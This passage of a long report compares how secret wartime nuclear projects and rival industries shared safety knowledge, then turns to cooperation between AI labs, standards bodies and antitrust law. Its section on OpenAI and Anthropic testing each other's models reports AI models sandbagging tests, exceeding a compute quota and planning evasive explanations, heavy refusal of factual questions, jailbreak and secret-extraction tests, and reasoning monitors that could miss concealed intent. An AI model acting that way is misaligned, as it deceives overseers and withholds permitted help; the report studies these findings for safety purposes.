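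In his notes he also complained of a "question-answer game", in which engineers asked the scientists isolated questions. Asked for a safe distance between reactors, the scientists would assume the worst and say ten miles. If they had known how much labour and time that distance required, they would have suggested a compromise. Here, dividing up the problem may have produced too much caution. The scientists had accepted a water-cooled reactor they didn't think anyone could make safe, because they were willing to "sacrifice operational safety for speed". Telling them more would not necessarily have made the project more careful.

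### The uranium at Oak Ridge

The clearest story of secrecy causing danger comes from the Oak Ridge plants. Los Alamos kept sending instructions for measuring how much uranium-235 a sample contained, and the plant staff kept getting the measurements wrong. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting, against the army's policy. Feynman says Segrè saw workers moving a large tank of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle purified uranium the same way. When they said yes, he asked whether it might explode.

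The army had considered the danger. It knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed and expected the plant never to hold that much in one place. But water slows neutrons, which makes them far better at causing fission. A bare sphere of highly enriched uranium must weigh about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, but less than one kilogram can be enough when dissolved in water. Such a reaction would release a burst of radiation that could kill the people nearby. It wouldn't destroy the plant, though Feynman talked of it blowing up.

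Two groups at Los Alamos calculated safe limits, and Feynman went to Oak Ridge to deliver them. He found boxes stacked on both sides of a wall, close enough to affect each other. An officer told him to give the staff rules without explaining the physics. Feynman answered that nobody could follow the rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos wouldn't accept responsibility for the plant unless the staff were told. A colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed. The engineers then formed groups to make their own calculations, and redesigned the new plant so that one stuck valve couldn't cause an accident.

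Other accounts confirm Feynman's visit but not the dramatic details. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* says only that he went briefly to help with safety measures. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History adds that he helped engineers calculate how to store material without causing an accidental chain reaction. Both are short biographies, which would probably have left out an argument with a colonel even if it happened. Feynman told the story about thirty years later, to an audience that wanted to laugh, and the published version mistakenly gives the decimal for 1/243 as the value of 1/273. The hazard was real, but we have only Feynman's word for the five-minute decision.

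Understanding the physics was not enough to keep people safe. Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, who knew it well, died after separate accidents with plutonium at Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946. In 1958, when the physics was no longer secret, enriched uranium solution drained into a drum at Oak Ridge and exposed eight workers to radiation. Still, the wartime episode shows that a rule about who needs to know can fail when the people applying it don't understand the danger. The army could fix the problem by letting one part of the project talk to another, without publishing anything. An AI lab could do the same with a cloud provider or a customer that runs its models.

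### Fusion after 1958

Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones. The particles in a hot plasma carry an electric charge, so researchers tried to hold the plasma in place with magnetic fields. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all began secret programmes around 1950, partly because a fusion machine might produce neutrons for making bomb material.

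The secrecy weakened in 1956, when Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project, gave a surprisingly frank lecture about fusion at a British laboratory. In September 1958 the three countries disclosed their work at a conference in Geneva. They had built similar machines and had similar trouble keeping plasmas from twisting out of shape and escaping. An American, Richard Post, and a Russian, Gersh Budker, had independently invented the same kind of magnetic trap. Martin Kruskal and Vitaly Shafranov had separately found the same limit on how much current a plasma could carry before becoming unstable.

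This is better evidence of duplication than the Navier–Stokes quarrel, because several government programmes had spent years on the same problems and could finally compare their records. Some of the repetition was useful, since two groups that reach the same limit independently can be more confident in it. Even with openness, progress was slow for most of the following decade because the physics was hard.

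In 1968 Lev Artsimovich's group in Moscow reported that its tokamak, a ring-shaped machine with a current flowing through the plasma, had reached about ten million degrees and was leaking much less heat than expected. Many Western physicists suspected that a few unusually fast electrons had distorted the measurement. Artsimovich invited a team from Britain's Culham laboratory to check it, and in 1969 the team brought its own laser to Moscow and shone it through the plasma. Moving electrons change the colour of the light they scatter, so the spread of colours shows how hot the electrons are. Nicol Peacock and his colleagues confirmed the Soviet figures in *Nature* that November.

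Princeton converted its main fusion machine into a tokamak within months, and laboratories in several countries built their own. ITER is also a tokamak. The Soviet results were already public, but they persuaded no one to change course until the Soviets let a sceptical rival come in and check them with a better instrument. An AI lab that vouches for a model's safety could similarly let a competitor run its own tests on that model.

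The check may also have narrowed fusion research too much. Most American researchers dropped the stellarator, a rival design that holds plasma without a large current through it, and decades later other groups revived it with some success. This resembles the laboratory groups that all rushed to the answer that looked best. We can't know whether fusion would have advanced faster with more variety, and we can learn little about danger from this case because none of these experiments could have caused a catastrophe.

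### How AI differs

The US government was the sole owner of the wartime bomb project. It paid for the factories, decided who could work there, and could prosecute people who leaked secrets. AI labs can't impose a common rule on each other, and their staff can leave for a competitor. Breit's voluntary publication ban worked partly because almost every important paper passed through a few journals, whereas an AI researcher can post a paper or model weights online in minutes.

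Government control has its own risks. Wellerstein writes that the Manhattan Project's leaders worried about Congress in a way they didn't worry about Germany, because Congress could cut off their money. Most members approved the funding without knowing its purpose. A merged national AI project could likewise hide its work from the people with the power to stop it, as well as from foreign spies.

War also gave the physicists a common enemy and a reason to accept secrecy. It made them hurry, partly because they didn't know how much progress Germany had made. Emery-Xu and colleagues name this uncertainty as one reason the United States put development ahead of safety, and they quote Albert Einstein, who later said he would have "done nothing for the bomb" if he had known that Germany would fail. This fits the finding that knowing a rival is far behind can make a race less intense. But the project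 didn't slow down when evidence arrived that there was no German bomb to fear. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning this, but almost all his colleagues stayed, and the first test took place two months after Germany surrendered.

In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr argued that lasting secrecy about nuclear weapons would fail and that countries needed to be open with each other, but he couldn't persuade Roosevelt or Churchill. He later described openness as the only way to avoid a deadly arms race. The arms race that followed is consistent with his warning, but it doesn't prove that Stalin would have accepted an offer of openness or kept to it.

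Nuclear and AI secrets differ most in how useful they are on their own. Someone who learned how a bomb worked in 1945 still needed uranium or plutonium, and factories that only a rich state could build. An AI training method is similarly limited, since using it at the frontier takes billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Model weights are more like a finished bomb, because anyone with enough chips can run the model immediately, but a thief can also copy them. The nuclear cases therefore give stronger support for guarding weights than for withholding papers.

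The American government had to make similar distinctions after the war. In November 1945 a committee of leading project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Urey, designed a system for deciding which documents to release. Wartime rules had treated information as either dangerous or not, but the committee recognised degrees of danger. Wellerstein says that its report became the foundation of all later American policy on declassifying nuclear research. The committee could make these distinctions partly because its members had worked across the whole project and could judge what each document would reveal. No comparable group has had access to the research of all the frontier AI labs.

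## Rivals who share safety knowledge

Unlike the teams on the wartime bomb project, competing companies have no common owner, and each has reasons to hide its mistakes. Even so, power companies, airlines, biologists and chip makers have all found ways to share some of what they know with their rivals, though makers of self-driving cars mostly haven't.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but realised their mistake in time. In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same mistake, and about half the reactor core melted. The two reactors came from the same manufacturer, but nobody had clearly warned the Three Mile Island operators about what happened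 in Ohio.

Before the accident at Three Mile Island, each nuclear utility had behaved like an "island unto itself", according to a history quoted by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which looked at how other dangerous industries had become safer. The accident damaged the reputation of all the utilities. Bill Lee, the president of Duke Power, later said they had realised that "we're all held hostage by the performance of the weakest among us", according to the industry newsletter NEI Insight (1999).

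In December 1979 the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It inspects plants separately from the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the National Commission describes how it worked in about 2010:

1. **Inspection.** A team of about 20 visited every site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from utilities other than the one under inspection. The whole process took five to six weeks, including two at the plant.
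2. **Lessons.** INPO posted useful findings on a private website, without the plant's name.
3. **Grades.** Each plant got a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president revealed every grade to the utilities' chief executives in a closed room. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but no plant had received one since the late 1980s.
4. **Money.** The utilities' mutual insurance company could look at the grades, and it charged the best plants lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would probably have lost its cover.

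INPO also had to show that it would act against a member. From 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. The NRC eventually ordered a shutdown. When the owner submitted a plan to reopen, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several executives lost their jobs.

People living near a plant can't see its grade. INPO voluntarily gives the NRC some of its safety reports, and a campaign group sued to make them public. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could keep them confidential, as ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) explains. The reports contained candid comments from plant employees, who might have said less if they had expected their comments to be published. INPO also wrote to the NRC to object that the regulator was comparing plants and putting pressure on them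 using performance figures the utilities had developed together.

### Fewer emergency shutdowns

A reactor shuts down automatically when its instruments detect a problem. These shutdowns put heavy stress on equipment and often follow a breakdown or an operator's mistake, so they are a reasonable but indirect measure of safety. The median American plant had 7.3 unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and none in 2000, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020). The institute is the industry's lobby group, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports a similar trend, from over 500 shutdowns across the industry in 1985 to about 50 in 2007.

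The best statistical study, *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996), followed the risk of unplanned outages at 47 plants that were running before the accident. It adjusted for how long each plant had been running and how recently it had refuelled. Compared with 1976–79, the average risk was 20% lower in 1980–85 and nearly 50% lower in 1986–91. It also found that the plants that started with the highest risk improved most. Peer pressure on the weakest plants would produce this pattern. Luck would too, since a plant that has had some unusually bad years will tend to look better later, but luck can't explain the fall in the average.

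It is much harder to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every American nuclear utility had joined by the end of 1980, so there were no non-members for comparison. The NRC also became much stricter at the same time. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats the accident as causing a sudden and permanent increase in government regulation, and David and colleagues describe the NRC as leading the safety effort. Both bodies pushed for better training, and the number of full-scale control-room simulators rose from 12 in 1979 to 71 in 1988. Utilities also had a commercial reason to prevent unplanned outages, which cost them money.

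### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The 1986 Chernobyl disaster led operators elsewhere to found a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in Moscow in May 1989, when the Cold War still divided their governments. World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO* reports that WANO modelled many of its programmes on INPO's, including peer inspections and a shared database of operating experience. It now links all 115 nuclear power plant operators, in 34 countries, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*.

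WANO didn't prevent the 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, where a tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems and three reactors melted down. WANO's chairman, Laurent Stricker, admitted that the industry had been overconfident. Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011) reports that WANO had shared lessons about operating reactors but not yet about designing them, and that safety reviews often assumed only one reactor at a site would fail. Members had shared a lot of knowledge without asking about the danger that Fukushima faced. WANO has since begun giving chief executives a numerical rating after each inspection, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past*. INPO had done this decades earlier.

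### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instructions on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

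The Federal Aviation Administration started a national safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes names before sharing them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually escapes a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that people will admit mistakes to a body that can't punish them. But we can't tell from the reports how common a mistake is, because nobody knows how many people stay silent.

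Airlines later began to pool data recorded by their aircraft. Since 2007 MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, has run a system that combines flight recordings and safety reports from many airlines. An airline can compare itself with the industry average without seeing any competitor's data, and the FAA has agreed not to use the data to punish anyone.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team is the main body that acts on such evidence. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA formed it in the late 1990s after several deadly crashes. Its members study accidents, choose the most promising remedies and track whether airlines adopt them. They set out to cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 80% in ten years and reported a cut of 83%.

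The team can't take credit for all of that, because flying had been getting safer for decades. According to the National Commission's figures, American airlines had 14 or 15 major accidents a year in the 1950s and four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew at least tenfold, so the accident rate per flight had already fallen by more than 95%. The FAA also required one of the most important remedies of the team's first decade, equipment that warns pilots about nearby terrain. And fatal crashes are so rare that one more or fewer can change the result a lot.

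Pooled data helps only if somebody acts on it. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records of more than 15,000 close encounters between helicopters and airliners there since October 2021. The FAA had this data before the crash but had not moved the helicopter route.

### Biologists pause their own research

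Recombinant DNA techniques, which join genes from different organisms, worried some of their inventors in the early 1970s. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone the riskiest experiments. Researchers appear to have complied, even though they were competing to publish first.

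In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the danger. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary good practice, while riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. They put off a few experiments, such as those with genes from highly dangerous microbes. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the next few years as experience suggested the dangers were smaller than people had feared.

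Critics objected that scientists had written their own rules. Senator Edward Kennedy said the scientists were making public policy, "and they were making it in private." The organisers had also left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents reviewed it. The panel let the work resume with a few extra safeguards, so involving the public didn't stop the research.

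Asilomar is good evidence that competing researchers can agree to stop for a while. It is weaker evidence that the pause prevented any harm, because the feared accidents might never have happened anyway. Berg later doubted that companies would agree as easily. Most of the scientists in 1975 worked at public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many of their successors work for companies with products to protect.

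### Chip makers and a common supplier problem

The research consortium SEMATECH served commercial goals more than safety. Fourteen American chip companies formed it in 1987 because Japanese rivals were taking their market. The government contributed about $100 million a year, roughly half the budget.

The chip makers in SEMATECH had planned to develop manufacturing processes together, but they were reluctant to share their best methods. SEMATECH therefore began working with their equipment suppliers instead. Every chip maker wanted better machines and common standards for testing them, and none had to reveal how it used the machines. Some smaller members felt they gained little from this, and three companies had left by 1993.

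The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in the 1990s that SEMATECH reduced its members' research spending by about $300 million a year, or 9%. They compared members with other American chip companies before and after 1987. Members probably saved money because they stopped paying separately for the same work. This is some of the most direct evidence that sharing cuts duplication. But spending doesn't measure discoveries, so the members may also have done less research. They were also mostly larger and older than the other companies, and their spending might have changed anyway. If the savings were real, the members could have paid for SEMATECH themselves, and they gave up government funding in the mid-1990s.

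### Crash data as a trade secret

Self-driving car companies could save lives by telling each other about crashes and near misses. *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examines why they rarely do, using 2023 interviews with twelve people from twelve organisations, most of them carmakers or self-driving technology companies.

The interviewees all thought sharing would be useful. One complained that cars from rival companies drive around the San Francisco Bay Area and "just collect the same data over and over", which is duplication in plain view. They didn't consider privacy or technical problems decisive either, since companies already blur faces and have tools for handling huge files. What worried them was how much a rival could learn from the data:

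- A collection of dangerous moments shows what a company considers dangerous, and working that out can take longer than finding a solution.
- The format and labels give clues about the company's sensors and AI models, including unreleased ones.
- The recordings show where the cars fail.
- They may also show who was legally at fault.

Good data is also expensive. One company had 600 to 700 people labelling it. Another interviewee called data "the new gold" because the first company to solve a problem is the first to reach the market.

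Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed twelve people recruited through their own contacts, too few to represent the whole industry. But they wanted to learn people's reasons rather than measure how common each one was. Companies report crashes when the law requires it and disclose little more, which fits the reasons the interviewees gave. Some interviewees were more hopeful about training a common model on each company's data without moving the data. This would spread some of the lessons, though outsiders still couldn't examine the crashes.

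### What made sharing possible

| | Threat to all | Trusted go-between | Protection for reports | Government role | Safety separate from trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power (US) | Three Mile Island | INPO | Yes | Strict regulator | Mostly |
| Airlines (US) | Crashes | NASA, MITRE | Yes | Strict regulator | Mostly |
| Recombinant DNA | Fear of an accident | Scientists' committee | Little need | Research funder | Yes |
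| SEMATECH | Japanese rivals | The consortium | Little need | Paid half | Only for suppliers' equipment |
| Self-driving cars | Weak | None | Weak | Limited reporting rules | No |

With so few cases, nobody can prove which of these conditions are essential, but the cases differ enough to test each condition a little.

Biologists and chip makers cooperated without first having an accident, but they did need to believe that a threat would hurt them all. Self-driving companies may not believe this. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise's owner later closed the robotaxi business, while its rival Waymo kept expanding. AI labs haven't yet had an accident comparable to Three Mile Island. A serious accident would push them to cooperate if governments restricted every lab, but if only one lab suffered, its competitors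 might gain.

To share safety knowledge, rivals need a go-between they trust. The best test is aviation, where pilots who distrusted the FAA were willing to report to NASA. The go-between also has to put safety ahead of its members' other interests. In offshore drilling, the main lobby group wrote the safety standards, and industry representatives told the National Commission that these had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". AI has the industry-funded Frontier Model Forum and plans for a standards body, but neither has yet taken on a powerful member and won, as happened at Peach Bottom.

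**Protection for reports** matters when the useful information is about somebody's own failure. Pilots and nuclear operators needed it, but Berg and the chip makers had few failures of their own to report. AI labs would need it to share near misses, because disclosing them could lead to lawsuits or bad publicity. A 2025 California law required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and exempted the reports from public-records requests, but it didn't offer immunity in return. Antitrust law is a separate worry when competitors meet.

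Voluntary safety schemes have a poor record when no government can step in. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let the big investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" when he ended it in 2008. The chemical industry's safety code, Responsible Care, had no real penalties in its early years, and Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were improving more slowly than other chemical companies. Governments are paying more attention to AI, but the American commitments on outside audits are voluntary. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant, but no regulator does the same at every frontier AI lab.

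Rivals are more likely to share safety knowledge when they can separate safety from the product they sell. This condition best explains why nuclear utilities shared and self-driving companies didn't. In 1979 most American utilities had local monopolies, so a safer plant in Ohio took no customers from one in Pennsylvania. INPO survived after many states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s, which suggests that competition alone doesn't end sharing once it has begun. Airlines compete on fares and routes, and seldom advertise that they crash less than others. Self-driving companies compete mostly on how well their cars avoid crashes, so they have less reason to share what they learn about safety.

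AI labs fall between the airlines and the self-driving companies. A lab could describe how a model got around a safeguard, or which test failed to detect a dangerous ability, while revealing little about how it trained the model. Sharing a training method that makes a model both safer and more useful, or a large set of examples showing where its model fails, would be much harder. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that a lab may also want a reputation as "the only safe lab". A lab that wants this reputation has a reason to keep even harmless findings from competitors. Labs could therefore most easily begin with the kind of report that might have saved the TWA flight, which describes what nearly went wrong and what another crew should check.

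## When rival AI labs work together

AI labs have begun to cooperate on safety in a few small ways. They can share findings, such as a test result or a warning about a flaw; agree on standards, such as which tests a model must pass before release; or slow down together. Sharing a finding usually does a lab little harm, while slowing down could lose it the lead, so most of the cooperation so far has unsurprisingly been about findings.

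### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested the models then behind ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Each lab relaxed some of its models' safeguards to keep them from interfering with the tests.

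OpenAI (2025) published its results that August:

- **Keeping secrets.** Testers hid a password in a model's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores.
- **Resisting jailbreaks.** A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The Claude models generally resisted these less well than o3 and o4-mini.
- **Making things up.** Without web access, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of factual questions. OpenAI's reasoning models refused far less often, but they also invented more.
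- **Scheming.** OpenAI ran each model 100 times in each of 13 artificial situations that tempted it to cheat or deceive. There was almost no difference between the two companies' models.

Anthropic's tests also found weaknesses in OpenAI's models. VentureBeat reports that general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were susceptible to misuse, while both companies' reasoning models resisted it better.

The exercise was most useful where it found something a lab would probably have missed alone. When o3 schemed, its written reasoning was usually explicit, and in one run it planned which test questions to get wrong. Opus 4's reasoning was harder to interpret. In one situation it used a loophole to exceed its computing quota, and when challenged, it planned an explanation that avoided "directly admitting" this. A monitor that searches a model's reasoning for talk of lying might catch o3 and miss Opus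 4. OpenAI couldn't have learned this by testing only its own models.

The swap also revealed grading errors. In one jailbreak scenario the Claude models appeared to do worse than o3, but much of the gap came from mistakes by OpenAI's automatic grader. Once OpenAI allowed for these, the models were about level.

OpenAI warns against using the results to rank the two companies. It developed almost all the scheming scenarios by testing them on its own smaller models, so a Claude model might have done well partly because nobody had searched for its particular weak points. Some models also wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, which may have made them behave better.

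A more basic limit is that both labs tested models already on sale. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, the legal researcher Felstead (2025) calls this a potential shortfall and wants deeper cooperation that could find problems earlier. The obvious place to start would be the unreleased models that worry some of the labs' own staff.

There is little sign that the exercise changed any model. OpenAI says GPT-5 improved on several of the weaknesses, including flattery and help with misuse, but it had launched GPT-5 before publishing the results. It also says that Anthropic's findings generally matched what its researchers were already working on. That is mildly reassuring about OpenAI's own testing, but it suggests that the exercise was less useful.

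Anthropic expected such closely coordinated work to be "a small part of our safety evaluation portfolio", according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools earlier that month, because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken its terms by using Claude while building new GPT models. So two labs can test each other's products for safety during a commercial dispute, at least when the tests reveal nothing about how either one trains its models.

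### Papers signed by several labs

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations published a joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before answering. The model needs this text to keep track of its work on hard problems, so people can sometimes detect harmful intent by reading it.

The paper warns that monitoring models' reasoning could stop working. If a lab trains a model to produce reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts, and future designs may not reason in words. The paper recommends that developers measure how well people can monitor their models' reasoning and consider the result when deciding how to train and release the models.

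The paper shares a finding and proposes a standard without revealing any valuable method, which probably made it easier for researchers from so many rival labs to sign. But their employers didn't promise to follow its recommendations. If a model that reasons without words turned out to be cheaper or more capable, a lab that kept its models readable would be giving up an advantage.

Researchers can make some comparisons between labs without permission from most of them. Participants in a fellowship programme at Anthropic worked with researchers from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up, on more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a model to choose between two principles. They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and found that the models often responded very differently, even when they came from the same company. The scenarios also exposed contradictions in the written specification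 meant to guide a model's behaviour. Outsiders can do much of this work with ordinary access to the products, though again only after a company has released them.

### The Frontier Model Forum's private channel

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit set up by the industry, whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It pays for some independent safety research through an AI Safety Fund, and in March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share safety information with each other.

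According to the announcement, the agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. A warning of roughly this kind never reached TWA before the 1974 crash. However, Felstead found very few public details about how the sharing works. The members may have exchanged hundreds of warnings or almost none.

Nuclear operators rely on confidentiality too, so it isn't a fault in itself. But anyone can check whether their reactors are having fewer emergency shutdowns. AI has no comparable public count, so outsiders can't judge whether the Forum's channel has made models safer.

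### A call to slow down

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei posted a 3,800-word essay urging restraint in developing the most advanced AI so that researchers could better understand its dangers. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that the essay pushed fears about AI into the mainstream. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes the AI lab xAI, quickly endorsed the essay.

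Amodei also asked companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that his company, Anthropic, had been discussing this with the other two labs before the essay appeared. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, confirmed that the talks had been going on for several weeks and cited airlines as a precedent for companies helping each other with safety.

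Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and President Trump were against the standards body. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump to oppose it. On 14 September Trump mocked the push for slower development in a series of posts and called fears that AI could threaten human existence "a hoax".

Other governments were more receptive. On 22 September, twenty-one countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI. The next day, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and asked for national and international standards.

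In Gan's model, one lab slowing down alone reduces the danger much less than a common rule does. Altman's promise to slow down covers only OpenAI, and it is also hard to check because nobody outside the company knows how fast it would have gone otherwise.

### The planned Standards Authority

The talks produced a plan for an organisation tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three labs hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that its standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors. Nobody has yet explained how the organisation would enforce these standards.

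The labs took FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers, as their model. Brokers fund FINRA, and it can fine them or expel them from the business. Brokers who deal with the public can't simply leave it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. A lab, however, could presumably refuse to join the Standards Authority or leave after a bad audit.

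The labs initially wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. They may therefore end up copying FINRA without the federal oversight that makes its decisions enforceable. INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, by contrast had the backing of both a regulator and an insurer.

If the Authority opens, incident reporting could be its most valuable task. Labs that define an incident the same way can compare what went wrong, and a common reporting form would make the Forum's private channel more useful. If their contracts allow it, certified auditors could also carry lessons from one lab to another, as INPO's borrowed inspectors did.

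### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, two weeks after dismissing the dangers, Trump signed an AI safety accord with Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Musk's company. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes a voluntary scheme with four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards. The White House was considering whether to make it binding. But Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that at the launch the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

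The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force and agreed on these:

| By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Have minimum internal standards for the technical controls in place |
| Hire an external auditor | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |
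| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | |

The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

These are modest steps. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no date by which they must finish their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and learn nothing about its models for a year. Gan notes that the accord also has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the labs develop AI.

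The agreement also does little to reduce fragmentation. The six companies made parallel promises to the government, and none of the published milestones requires them to show each other anything. The minimum standards are internal, so each company could adopt different ones. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum but didn't sign the agreement.

### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law exists to stop competitors from acting together at their customers' expense, so it could hinder cooperation on safety. The main American rule, in the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, without considering whether they did any good. They judge most other agreements by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

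Felstead thinks most safety cooperation would probably survive an antitrust challenge. Labs that test each other's models, report incidents to each other or build a model together for safety research are unlikely to face serious legal trouble, and if somebody sued, a court would probably apply the rule of reason. The labs would have to avoid discussing some subjects. Two labs that agreed on a minimum price for their safest models, so that both could afford more safety research, would still be fixing prices. If one lab agreed to serve only businesses and the other only consumers, they would be dividing the market.

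Exchanging plans is also risky, because companies that know each other's future prices or release dates can compete less hard without agreeing to. A rival that tests an unreleased model could guess when it will launch and what it will be able to do. Cross-testing is most useful before release, but that is also when it needs the most legal care, so an independent evaluator might be safer than a competitor.

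### Agreements to pause

An agreement on how fast to release models is much harder to defend. A lab that promises its rivals it will delay a model is agreeing to supply less, which is what companies do when they want to push up prices.

Felstead examines a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops training and deploying it and tells the other labs. They pause work on similar models too, and nobody publishes related research. Everyone resumes once the labs have understood the danger and put precautions in place. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise this, and the legal risk depends on which one the labs choose:

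| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Little |
| Pausing agreement | The labs sign a contract to pause when a model fails | Considerable |
| Mutual auditor | Each lab hires the same auditor and promises to pause when told to | Uncertain |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

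With a mutual auditor, the labs sign no agreement with each other. But one lab's failed test would still stop its competitors' work, so a court might see the arrangement as a joint limit on output. The labs could argue that an independent auditor with objective tests leaves no room for collusion. Felstead thinks that argument has some chance of getting the arrangement judged by the rule of reason.

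Even OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it could be a problem. OpenAI can stop competing on its own, but assisting a rival requires the rival's consent, so the two would be agreeing that one of them leaves the market.

But American courts have held that companies don't break this rule merely by watching each other and behaving alike without an agreement. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which hold back because each can see the other doing so, might therefore be acting legally. They would need to be careful about how they get this information, since telling each other their development plans could itself look like collusion.

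Encouragement from the White House wouldn't solve the problem. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, and held that officials' tacit approval did not protect them. If the six companies added a speed limit to the accord, they would probably want a law authorising it.

### Does anyone need an exemption?

Lehane says OpenAI doesn't think the three labs need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety. The talks had already been under way for weeks, so it would have been hard for him to say otherwise. Anthropic was less sure in 2024, when it asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law permits.

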